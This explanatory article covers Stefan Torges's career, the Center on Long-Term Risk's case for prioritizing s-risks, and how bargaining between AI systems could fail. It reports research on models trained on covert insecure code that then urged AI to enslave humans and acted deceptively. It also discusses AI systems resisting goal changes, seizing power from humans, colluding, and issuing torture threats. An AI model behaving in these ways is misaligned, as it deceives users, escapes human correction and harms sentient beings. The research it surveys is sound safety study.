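# Stefan Torges on prioritizing s-risks and preventing conflict between AI systems

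## Stefan Torges and the mission of the Center on Long-Term Risk

Stefan Torges is a nonprofit manager and grantmaker who has helped lead organizations that work on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks). He comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity in London, Torges argued that powerful AI systems could fail to reach agreements with one another, with catastrophic results, even if each served its developers faithfully. He also argued that the developers were better placed than the systems to prevent this. The broader argument that people who care about the long-term future should prioritize s-risks appears mostly in texts that CLR and its predecessor published as organizations.

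### Career

Torges studied philosophy, neuroscience and cognitive science in Magdeburg. According to The Org's profile *Stefan Torges*, he then directed Raising for Effective Giving from December 2016 to December 2018. It was a fundraising project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity with about a dozen staff. In its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) announced that Torges had become co-executive director alongside Jonas Vollmer.

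In 2020 EAF put its s-risk work and that of its research project, the Foundational Research Institute, under one new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Torges took on part of CLR's operations work after the chief operating officer left. He also launched CLR's summer research fellowship, which first ran that year. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* (2020) reports that 67 people applied, nine took part over three months, and CLR made at least four hires as a direct result. In 2021 Torges replaced Vollmer as a manager of the CLR Fund, which makes grants to individuals and projects in the field.

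By The Org's dates, he was also managing director and co-executive director of the grantmaker Polaris Ventures, now called Macroscopic Ventures, from May 2021 to June 2023. He oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants there, according to Forethought's staff page *Stefan Torges*. The grantmaker aims to reduce risks from conflict and from malevolent users of AI, and to improve the welfare of AI systems. The EA Forum's entry *Macroscopic Ventures* lists CLR among its past grantees. Torges left CLR's staff in June 2023 and in 2024 became head of fellowship at Non-Trivial, an education organization for teenagers.

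He is now Head of Strategic Initiatives at Forethought, which works on questions such as how to prevent people from using AI to stage coups. The *Team* page of his former employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), lists him on the board of trustees in November 2026. As a trustee, he shares responsibility for the charity as a whole, but other people wrote the research agendas that CLR has published since he left the staff.

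### The basic terms

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) defined s-risks in two ways in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*. Informally, they are scenarios in which a significant fraction of future sentient beings are stuck in intense misery. More technically, they are risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. By that standard, even a war as terrible as those of the twentieth century would probably not qualify if civilization lasts for millions of years or spreads through space.

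Suppose that two AI systems built by rival developers each control enormous resources and are in dispute over more. One threatens to create vast numbers of artificial minds that can feel pain, and to torment them, unless the other gives way. The other has committed itself never to yield to threats, and the threatener has committed itself to follow through, so the torment begins even though neither system wanted this outcome. The example fits what Mia Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), called CLR's primary concern, namely suffering that advanced AI systems create deliberately while in conflict with each other.

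This concern is based on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and on suffering-focused ethics, a group of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. CLR holds a fairly moderate suffering-focused view, writing on its *About us* page that suffering, and especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". CLR is also committed to plural values and to cooperating with people who hold other views, and it counts the suffering of animals and possible artificial minds along with that of humans.

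Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the course of civilization. CLR considers it the most likely route to lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard to reverse. Torges uses "alignment" more narrowly than much of the literature does, to mean either that AI systems are trying to do what their developers want or that they are in fact doing it. A system that tries but fails would meet only the first condition. Torges's argument begins with the fact that neither condition concerns how one developer's system interacts with another's.

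### Which texts carry the case

Torges has published one detailed argument on the subject under his own name, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. He linked to it on March 9, 2021 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Writing in the first person, he says he wanted to sketch the whole path from the problem to possible interventions and accepted less depth as a result. He offers the article's models as examples of how one could study each question, not as robust conclusions.

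In the article, Torges also built on colleagues' earlier work, taking the underlying problem from a research agenda by Jesse Clifton of CLR and from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. In December 2020, CLR had described coordination between AI developers as a major theme of its year and promised a post on the governance challenges involved. Torges's article on that subject appeared three months later. He added a closer look at whether developers could be expected to coordinate, in what form, and what might help them.

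He calls the danger an existential risk whose worst cases could bring "human extinction or even worse outcomes". That phrase leaves room for s-risks, but it is not an argument for ranking them above other dangers. That argument is in the organizational posts published from Torges's forum account, stefan.torges: the launch of the EAF Fund (November 2018), CLR's plans for 2021 (December 2020), its annual report on 2021 (February 2022) and its fundraiser for 2023 (December 2022). These posts are written as "we", on behalf of the organization. Torges helped to run it and published them under his name, so it is reasonable to suppose that he broadly agreed with them, but they are weaker evidence of how he would weigh each reason himself.

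The same account has essays on other subjects, with no organizational "we" in their titles, including Europe's role in AI governance and what makes research teams productive. The public record is also thin because CLR left much of its research unpublished. In 2022 it wrote that it did so because drawing attention to s-risks could itself do harm.

### From several concerns to one main priority, 2018–2022

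CLR traces its origins to a Swiss student group formed in 2011. When it was called the Foundational Research Institute, it had a broad mission, which Lukas Gloor described in *Our Mission* as research on how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. The institute coined the term "s-risk" in 2016. EAF, meanwhile, ran local groups, raised several million dollars a year for other charities and campaigned in Zurich for a ballot initiative on development aid. Around 2019, it stopped or handed over much of this work to focus on s-risks.

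In November 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation launched a fund to reduce "the worst s-risks" from advanced AI. The fund started with $68,638 and two tiers of priorities. The upper tier covered decision theory, ways of aligning AI that would do comparatively little harm if they failed, AI governance, and macrostrategy, meaning research into which large questions matter most for the long-term future. The lower tier covered the theory and history of conflict and efforts to extend moral concern to all sentient beings.

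The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) listed conflict as one concern among several, but it already mattered more than its place in the lower tier suggests. EAF justified the work on decision theory partly by its hope for cooperative outcomes between AI systems, since conflicts were plausible causes of very bad outcomes. When a reader asked that year what set EAF's research apart from that of other groups concerned with the long-term future, EAF answered that in practice the difference was "a particular focus on conflict involving AI systems".

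Clifton's agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, turned that focus into a research program. CLR published it at the end of 2019, and Torges posted a link to it on the EA Forum on January 17, 2020. By December 2020, CLR was calling cooperation and conflict its "main priority". Its second priority was malevolence, which covered the danger from powerful people with traits such as sadism and how an AI system might come to prefer creating suffering. The malevolence work slowed in 2021, when a key staff member fell ill. At the start of 2022, CLR described its focus as conflict scenarios and the technical and philosophical aspects of cooperation.

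CLR's December 2022 fundraiser contains the last full statement of its priorities from Torges's time on the staff. Most of CLR's research was on AI conflict. It also worked on s-risk macrostrategy and on "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that acting on the values of distant agents makes them more likely to act on one's own. CLR was short of money and had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 percent, but it had begun testing large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, for behavior and reasoning relevant to conflict.

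### Two agendas in 2026

Those tests led to Taylor's 2024 agenda on how to measure the properties that would make an AI system more likely to start or escalate a catastrophic conflict. One such property is spite, which Taylor defines as a preference for frustrating the preferences of others. Vengefulness is spite toward those who seem to have wronged one, and punitiveness is a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes how CLR settled on two lines of work that year.

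Niels Warncke, who leads the empirical research, set out one of them in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*. Besides measuring traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, he now wants to understand how they arise and to steer them. His central idea is the persona, a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text in which traits are correlated. For example, a character who deceives people may often be cruel as well. The model picks up such bundles, and later training, which makes it into a helpful assistant, largely recombines them. If this later training strengthens one trait in a bundle, the model may start to show the others too, in situations the training never covered.

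Experimental evidence supports this. In a paper listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on requests unrelated to code, saying that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. When the researchers changed the training data so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehavior did not appear. The code alone therefore cannot explain the result, and a plausible explanation is the character that the training examples implied. In later work, the team saw misaligned answers in up to half of cases with some models.

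Tan and colleagues found a partial remedy in 2025 called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave it out afterwards. The trait then shows up much less, apparently because the instruction already accounts for the behavior, so training does less to change the model as a whole. But Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues, also on CLR's list, point out that prompts resembling the instruction can still bring the trait back.

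These experiments make it credible that an AI model can acquire a malicious character by accident, but they provide much less evidence about astronomical suffering. Warncke concedes that nobody has access to the future systems that worry CLR and that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so he looks for insights that would be useful in many scenarios. In July 2026 CLR decided to narrow the work to malevolent personas.

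Anthony DiGiovanni leads the other line of work, on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, DiGiovanni wants to keep AI companies and early AI systems from closing off this option by mistake. As in Torges's years, the danger is a catastrophic failure of bargaining between AI systems, and developers are the people to persuade. CLR says Clifton's agenda continues to influence this work in particular.

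The persona agenda is the larger change, though the malevolence research of 2020 was a forerunner. CLR now also considers AI systems that might want to create suffering outside any conflict. In the example of the two rival systems, torment was a means of pressure, and better bargaining could have made it pointless. A sadistic system with no rival would have nobody to bargain with, so preventing the suffering depends on the character its training produces.

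## The argument for putting s-risks first and focusing on conflict

In the December 2022 fundraiser that Torges posted on the EA Forum, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave donors three reasons to put s-risks first. Some people find the combination of suffering-focused ethics and longtermism convincing. Others doubt that the expected value of the future is high enough to make preventing human extinction more urgent than improving the future's quality. A donor might also support s-risk work simply because longtermists and AI safety researchers neglect it. These reasons rest on different premises, so a donor could accept one and reject the others.

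### What each reason assumes

The case from suffering-focused ethics needs the most premises. It assumes that effects on the far future matter greatly, that people alive today can predictably influence them, and that preventing intense suffering is among the most important moral aims. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, adds the premise that averting the worst outcomes reduces suffering more effectively than improving typical ones. The argument for this is that no civilization has yet filled space with minds that can suffer, so the future could add far more suffering than abolishing all of today's would remove.

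The moral premise has stronger and weaker versions. On the strictest views, no amount of happiness can make up for some forms of suffering. Milder views give suffering extra weight. According to a related position, the Asymmetry, it is bad to create a miserable life but at best neutral to create a happy one.

Someone can doubt the value of the future without accepting any of this. Preventing extinction is worth only as much as the future it preserves. A person who counts happiness and suffering equally, but expects them to nearly cancel out, has little reason to preserve the future and a strong reason to improve it, even if they don't expect it to be bad overall.

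Neglect is a practical reason to prioritize s-risks, because other people are less likely to have already taken the best opportunities in a neglected field. This holds only if s-risks are bad enough to deserve more attention than they get and extra work would make a difference. DiGiovanni also warns that s-risks may be less neglected than they look, because people with different goals may be reducing them unintentionally, for example by working against political polarization.

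The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had given a similar list when it launched its fund in 2018: a strong focus on suffering, pessimistic beliefs about the long-term future, and neglect. At that time it treated accepting longtermism and a significant chance that AI would profoundly shape the future as conditions for donating to the fund. In 2022 CLR asked donors to accept longtermism only as part of the first reason, together with suffering-focused ethics. It also replaced pessimism with a milder doubt about whether the future's expected value is high enough, which a moderate optimist could share.

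In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) came close to ranking the reasons for prioritizing s-risks. They wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds, so the best case for s-risk work came from "fairly strong normative assumptions or neglectedness considerations". This gives pessimism about the future little weight as a reason. They meant the guidelines to discourage public pessimism, which may have influenced the wording, but they also told writers to choose honesty over cooperation when the two conflicted.

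### From s-risks to AI

Suffering can be great without being permanent. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020, but people could still decide to end factory farming. CLR worries most about states that nobody could end, and believes such lock-in would most likely involve transformative AI.

The fundraiser states this as a belief, and DiGiovanni argues for it. Developers can copy an AI system far more easily than they can train another skilled person, so many copies with the same goals could do an enormous amount of work. An agent that judges plans by its present goals also has a reason to stop anyone from changing them, because a successor with different goals would serve the present ones less well. If such a system defeated its rivals and could prevent human interference, its goals might determine how resources, including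 those in space, are used for a very long time. People who influenced those goals beforehand could affect the distant future without predicting everything that happened in between.

The numbers also depend on whether digital minds could suffer, which is controversial among philosophers. When a reader asked the Effective Altruism Foundation whether the s-risks it had in mind mostly needed artificial sentience to reach an astronomical scale, it said yes. If digital minds could not suffer, suffering could still spread in some ways, for example if wildlife were taken to other planets, but AI systems would lose their most efficient way of creating it in vast amounts.

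### Comparing s-risks with extinction

An invented example makes the comparison concrete. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future will be good with a probability of 98 percent and an s-risk will occur with a probability of 2 percent. Count the good future as +1, extinction as 0 and the s-risk as −k, so that k is the number of good futures needed to make up for one s-risk. One project lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Since survival can lead to either future, the project gains

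0.001 × (0.98 − 0.02k).

Another project leaves the probability of extinction unchanged and moves 0.1 percentage points from the s-risk to the good future. It gains

0.001 × (1 + k).

With k = 10, the gains are 0.00078 and, for the s-risk project, 0.011, so the s-risk project does about 14 times as much good. Even with k = 1, where the s-risk is only as bad as the good future is good, the s-risk project does about twice as much good. At k = 49, the expected value of survival falls to zero.

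Suffering-focused ethics raises k, and doubts about the future raise the 2 percent. But the example assumes that both projects can change probabilities by the same amount, which is disputed. If the s-risk were only 0.01 percent likely, eliminating it completely would gain 0.0011 at k = 10, hardly more than the 0.0010 from averting 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk. Neglect matters because early work on a problem may change its probability more than later work.

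An EA Forum post, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, makes a similar comparison with a lottery. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, while reducing s-risks raises the average value of the tickets people already hold. Almost everyone can agree that reducing s-risks is an improvement, all else being equal. But money and researchers are limited, so this agreement does not establish that s-risks should come first.

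Some philosophers think such sums could not settle the question anyway. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) draws on the ethics of imposing risks on other people. It may be right to drive a badly injured person to the hospital faster than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but it would be wrong to endanger them equally just to make someone else's pleasure more intense. Knutsson applies this to efforts to fill the future with happy lives. The people who suffered in a terrible future would probably not be the ones who would have flourished in a good one, and they could not consent to the risk. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

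This gives s-risks priority without requiring a high value of k, but the argument will be less convincing to people who think creating happy lives is itself important. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists at all, though he says his analysis does not merely apply this view. He expects the main objection to s-risk work to be opportunity cost, including the neglect of people and animals who are suffering now. He responds by looking for measures that both reduce s-risks and help those suffering now, such as helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defenses.

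Moral uncertainty is an argument for prioritizing extinction risks instead, because humanity can keep reflecting on what matters and correct its mistakes only if it survives. DiGiovanni replies that survival does not guarantee this opportunity, since AI systems might permanently take power from humans, or settlers might spread so far through space that they could no longer coordinate. Preserving humanity's options would then require preventing some of the outcomes that worry CLR.

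### Why conflict comes first

The preface to CLR's research agenda lists malevolence, accident and conflict as possible sources of s-risks. CLR's researchers judge conflict to be among the most important, tractable and neglected of these, in a passage that the Effective Altruism Foundation quoted in its plans for 2020. The researchers add that strategic threats by powerful AI systems, or by humans with AI assistance, against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". They cite the Cold War as a precedent for dangerous threats, but give no probabilities for the three sources.

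Malevolence requires a powerful agent that wants suffering for its own sake or as revenge. Suffering could also arise by accident. For example, a civilization might use minds that suffer as cheap labor, or a small error might make an AI system seek suffering instead of trying to prevent it. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless case at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. Conflict can lead to suffering without a malevolent agent or a bug, because suffering can be useful to an agent that is otherwise indifferent to it.

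In the example of the two rival AI systems, one threatened to torment artificial minds because the other acted for people who care about all sentient beings. If the other had cared only about its factories, the first would have threatened the factories instead. The more the target cares about suffering, the more leverage a threat to cause it provides. An AI system that faithfully serves compassionate people is exposed to such threats because of their values, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

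Most of the harm comes when a threat fails. The target may think the threatener is bluffing, or it may follow a rule of never giving in, since giving in would invite more threats. At that point the threatener would often do better to back down. But it may have committed itself in advance to carrying out the threat, because a target can easily ignore a threat that can be dropped. Bargaining theory covers why capable and rational agents might fail to reach an agreement before that point. One proposed remedy, surrogate goals, would redirect threats toward something harmless.

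The expected suffering from this path depends on how often agents make such threats, how often the threats fail, how often the threateners then carry them out, and how much suffering each carried-out threat causes. A low value for any of these factors reduces the total, and nobody has good estimates for them. CLR's priority rests largely on how much suffering a carried-out threat could cause.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assessed the agenda in his research digest, the Alignment Newsletter. He thought the focus made sense for people whose ethics make s-risks far more important than extinction. He saw few plausible paths to s-risks, since an AI system without morals would have little reason to prefer that humans suffer rather than not exist. He considered conflict and threats that are carried out the most plausible path. For people who think s-risks are worse than extinction, but not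 overwhelmingly so, he expected other safety research to do more good, because an AI system that does not care about humans seemed to him both more likely and easier to address by technical means.

Shah thus accepted CLR's choice of conflict over other causes of s-risks, but he accepted putting s-risks first only for people with a strong moral view. One reader replied that some of the agenda's questions, such as when humans would believe an AI system's commitments, also matter for ordinary safety work. Shah still thought other technical work would do more, though he could imagine the agenda being quite important for research on strategy.

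### Are s-risks likely enough, and preventable enough?

A very bad future requires not only a failure to control AI but a specific kind of failure, because most goals an AI system might have would leave it indifferent to suffering. Threats also require at least two powerful agents, one of which can hurt something the other cares about. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction and that there is no direct evidence for them. The reply is that technology may increase both the power to cause suffering and the number of situations in which causing it is useful, even if no one comes to want suffering.

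Prevention may also be easier than full alignment. A developer who could not make an AI system share human values might still keep it from becoming vengeful or making reckless commitments. DiGiovanni presents this as a possibility and adds the condition that the problem must be hard or obscure enough that other developers would not solve it anyway. If every AI company would remove vengeful tendencies for ordinary commercial reasons, a specialized charity would add little.

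CLR's fundraiser included an unusually mixed testimonial from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He supported the claim of neglect, saying that he was glad someone was doing CLR's job and that nobody else was even trying. But he saw only occasional, small progress, and said he would support CLR more strongly if it spent less effort on "what seem to me like obvious dead-ends". Charities choose their testimonials to attract donors, so his criticism is stronger evidence than his praise.

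### Can anyone know the long-run effects?

Even if s-risks are likely enough to matter, people may be unable to tell which actions reduce them, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) argue that where evidence is very thin, a person should hold a range of probabilities instead of one precise number. One option is then better overall only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range and better under some.

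They illustrate this with a choice between two donations. Giving to a malaria charity saves a child, which is worth 10 units, while giving to another charity grants a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. The world's resources may later run out, which would harm future people by 100 units, or they may last, which would add 50. If the donor grants the wish, the probability that resources run out is 30 percent, and the expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If the donor saves the child, that probability could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent because of population growth, so the expected value is between −60 and 15. Since 6 is inside that range, neither donation is clearly better.

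Kollin and colleagues propose to "bracket", or set aside, the people for whom the donor cannot tell which option is better. That leaves a choice between 10 and 1, so saving the child is better. They say this method favors neartermism, the view that near-term effects should guide decisions, because people are usually more clueless about the distant future.

The usual longtermist reply is that some events lock in the future and so make it predictable. DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, had given a version of this reply in the guide to s-risks. In the paper, Kollin and colleagues answer that we can know which locked-in state is better without knowing which actions lead to it. Following the philosopher Simon Friederich, they point out that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. This objection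 challenges the step by which CLR moves from s-risks to work on AI, though three of the paper's four authors were at CLR themselves.

A reader commenting on an EA Forum post that shares the paper's title, *Bracketing cluelessness*, objected that AI might soon kill many of the people who would receive malaria nets. Bracketing the distant future would leave that danger in the calculation, so bracketing might still favor AI safety over nets. The objection helps CLR less, because most victims of an s-risk would live far in the future.

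Others in the field have not settled the matter. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni's related arguments, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it wants interventions that look beneficial on balance even after accounting for deep uncertainty about the long-term future. This standard is demanding because each proposal must still look beneficial once the ways it could backfire are considered.

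### When talking about s-risks may do harm

Publicity is one way such work can backfire. Kollin and colleagues note that warnings about catastrophes can show malicious people new opportunities to cause harm. CLR says it leaves much research unpublished because of the danger of drawing attention to s-risks. It had also worried about well-meaning readers. In the example above, anyone who sets k higher than 49 would conclude that extinction is better than survival, and might act on that conclusion.

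Vollmer and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines largely to prevent this. They were most concerned about people who expect the future to contain more bad than good, take ideas very literally, and feel entitled to act alone against the values of everyone else. They argued that violence or sabotage would be wrong by ordinary moral standards, and that attempts to cause extinction would probably fail and might increase suffering. They asked writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be, to include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views, and to be careful with vivid descriptions of suffering.

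EAF developed the guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In return, Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked other longtermists to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about extinction. He also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might dispute, such as the belief that future lives will be good on average. Several leading organizations and philosophers endorsed the document, including Open Philanthropy, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

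Some people thought the exchange was unfair. One reader complained to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) that suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own moral views, while other longtermists only had to mention outcomes they already considered terrible. EAF replied that both documents asked for much the same balance and that most of the people it consulted were in favor. The complaint has some merit, because Beckstead did not ask anyone to present the best arguments for suffering-focused ethics. On November 2, 2019, Knutsson sent Torges questions about the guidelines, quoted the passage that recommends works with opposing moral views, and asked whether he could publish the answers.

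This caution makes the case for s-risk work harder for outsiders to judge. CLR may have better evidence on how often threats would fail, or on how much its work could change that, but donors and critics cannot check research it keeps private.

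## How bargaining between AI systems could fail

The first half of Torges's article is about bargaining failure, which leaves each party much worse off than under an agreement they could have reached. The danger arises in multipolar scenarios, futures with several powerful AI systems instead of one. The systems might fight a war, or they might waste much of what they could have gained by working together. Torges does not explain how a failed negotiation would lead to astronomical suffering, but CLR does in its argument about threats.

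### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Torges regards both governments as roughly "aligned" with human values, since each would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe. Both would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war. He argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been certain of avoiding it. Alignment would be enough only if the two sides had identical goals and both knew it. The crisis ended peacefully, so the analogy shows that well-meaning rivals can come close to disaster, but not how often they would fail to avoid it.

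*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also says that alignment does not prevent conflict between systems whose developers or users want different things. It distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when pricing programs keep prices high.

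Hammond and colleagues define conflict much more broadly than war, as any outcome that agents with partly opposed interests could have improved for one of them without hurting another. For example, they describe tests in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to solve much miscoordination, but they warn that conflict may get worse as AI systems become more capable.

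### Why rational agents fight

Torges draws on a tradition in international relations that treats war as failed bargaining. Its central text is a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things of value, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) lists Fearon's three explanations for why rational agents might fight anyway. They may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over.

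Clifton considers the third explanation the least plausible. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 20. War is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If both trust a simulator that gives the first country the same 60 percent chance, they can run it once and award the territory to the winner. This is worth 60 to the first country and 40 to the second, so both gain. But the loser must honor the result, which brings back the problem of commitment.

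AI systems might solve the problems of information and commitment much better than states do. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Sammy Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton suggests that AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to uphold a treaty. But these abilities might come too late. Early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves, and a system that stopped to make itself transparent could fall behind a rival. Partial progress could even do harm, because agents that can commit more credibly may make more threats.

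The series adds miscoordination to the causes of costly conflict. Even if two agents know each other's strength exactly and are able to bind themselves to a treaty, they can still commit to different treaties. Spite and similar preferences make each of these problems worse by leaving fewer settlements that an agent prefers to fighting.

### Choosing between fair agreements

Torges calls this difficulty the mixed-motive coordination problem. The parties must settle on the same Pareto-optimal outcome out of several, but they prefer different ones. He explains it with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people would rather go to either concert together than go alone, but one prefers Stravinsky and the other Bach. In the version below, two AI systems choose at the same time. The payoffs are illustrative, and the first system's payoff is listed first.

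| | Second system chooses Stravinsky | Second system chooses Bach |
|---|---|---|
| First system chooses Stravinsky | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First system chooses Bach | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The two concerts could represent two ways of dividing a territory, and the zeros could represent a war. A system that maximizes the total payoff picks Stravinsky, since 7 is more than 6, while a system that equalizes payoffs picks Bach. If two developers each build in a different one of these rules, their systems choose different concerts every time and both get nothing.

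The systems can fail to coordinate even when neither is selfish. Suppose the first system, which would enjoy Stravinsky more, follows the equalizing rule, while the second maximizes the total. Each then chooses the other's favorite concert, so they end up at different ones. A third reasonable rule, associated with the mathematician John Nash, is to maximize the product of the payoffs. If the systems could use a lottery that both can see, they would go to Stravinsky three times out of four under this rule, with expected payoffs of 4.5 and 2.25.

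Without a shared rule, the systems might choose at random. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to the other's. This game has one such equilibrium in which both randomize: the first system picks Stravinsky 60 percent of the time and the second picks it 37.5 percent of the time. They meet at Stravinsky in 22.5 percent of cases and at Bach in 25 percent, and they choose different concerts in the other 52.5 percent. Their expected payoffs are 1.875 and 1.2. Each system would do better if they met at the concert it likes less, where the first would get 3 and the second 2.

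In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) formalized the problem and tested it on small learning agents. In a symmetric game, where one concert gives the players payoffs of 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, every impartial rule selects a coin toss that both players can see. In an asymmetric game, impartial rules can select different outcomes. The researchers trained agents with methods designed to produce cooperation, then paired them with their training partners or with agents from other training runs.

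In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, agents cooperated well with unfamiliar partners. In asymmetric games, they did slightly worse when both followed the same idea of fairness, and much worse when they followed different ones. Some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. One training method produced different agreements in different runs, although nobody had given it different ideas of fairness.

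Agents that could switch between rules did much better, and failed to coordinate only when no rule was acceptable to both. But an agent that accepts either rule ends up following the one chosen by an opponent that accepts only one. Developers therefore have a reason to build inflexible systems, although the risk of getting nothing is also a reason to build flexible ones. These agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real rivals usually would not.

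### When a threat looks like a bluff

Torges's prior selection problem concerns what the parties believe. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before it sees new evidence. In an invented example, one AI system demands resources from another and threatens to harm it for refusing. The target would lose 10 units of value by conceding and 100 if the threat were carried out. It should concede if it thinks the threat is more than 10 percent likely to be real.

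The threatener expects the target to put that probability at 50 percent. Refusing would then mean an expected loss of 50, so the threatener is confident of success and commits itself to carrying out the threat. But the target thinks the probability is only 5 percent, so it expects to lose only 5 by refusing. It refuses and loses the full 100. The threatener gains nothing and loses whatever resources it uses to inflict the harm. It would not have made the threat if it had known the target's belief, and the target would have conceded if it had known about the commitment.

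The standard solution in game theory assumes that the agents know each other's priors. Torges sees no reason to expect this of AI systems. Many priors are reasonable, and no rule of rationality determines which are right. A system's priors could depend on the random numbers used to start its training, or on the opponents it happened to meet. More experience might not remove differences between systems' priors, because the same past behavior can support several theories about what another agent will do next.

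Torges concedes that different priors need not lead to catastrophe. If the target had overestimated the danger, it would have given in and nobody would have carried out the threat. He still thinks misperception is much more likely to cause conflict than to prevent it.

### Why separate development makes a mismatch likelier

A system that fails to reach agreements during training will usually earn lower rewards, so it learns to reach agreements with the kinds of partners it meets there. A system from another developer may be quite different from those partners. Torges therefore expects both problems to be much more likely, or more catastrophic, when developers work independently.

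He compares this to growing up in different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Torges cites a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which mean offers among Western university students usually ranged from 42 to 48 percent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, the means ranged from 25 to 57 percent. He also cites a meta-analysis that found systematic cultural differences in how people responded to offers, though not in the offers.

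Studies in which people from different cultures play each other are more relevant. Most find less cooperation and more competition than when the players share a culture. Torges considers this only weak evidence, because the studies do not seem to control carefully for distrust of strangers. Two people with the same idea of fairness might still cooperate less if they distrusted each other.

Hammond and colleagues tested how incompatible conventions affect AI models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers chose the conventions to be incompatible, so the experiment measures the damage from a mismatch, not how often separate development would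 produce one. The task was also easier than bargaining because neither model had a reason to prefer one side of the road.

### Could the systems solve the problem themselves?

Torges doubts that developers can leave all this to their AI systems, even though these could become far better negotiators than any human. First, training may already have fixed a system's priors or its idea of an acceptable deal. Second, choosing a common rule is another bargaining problem, since each rule favors someone. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". In the concert game, the first system wants both systems to maximize the total payoff, while the second wants both to equalize payoffs. They would need a rule for choosing between these rules, and could disagree about that too.

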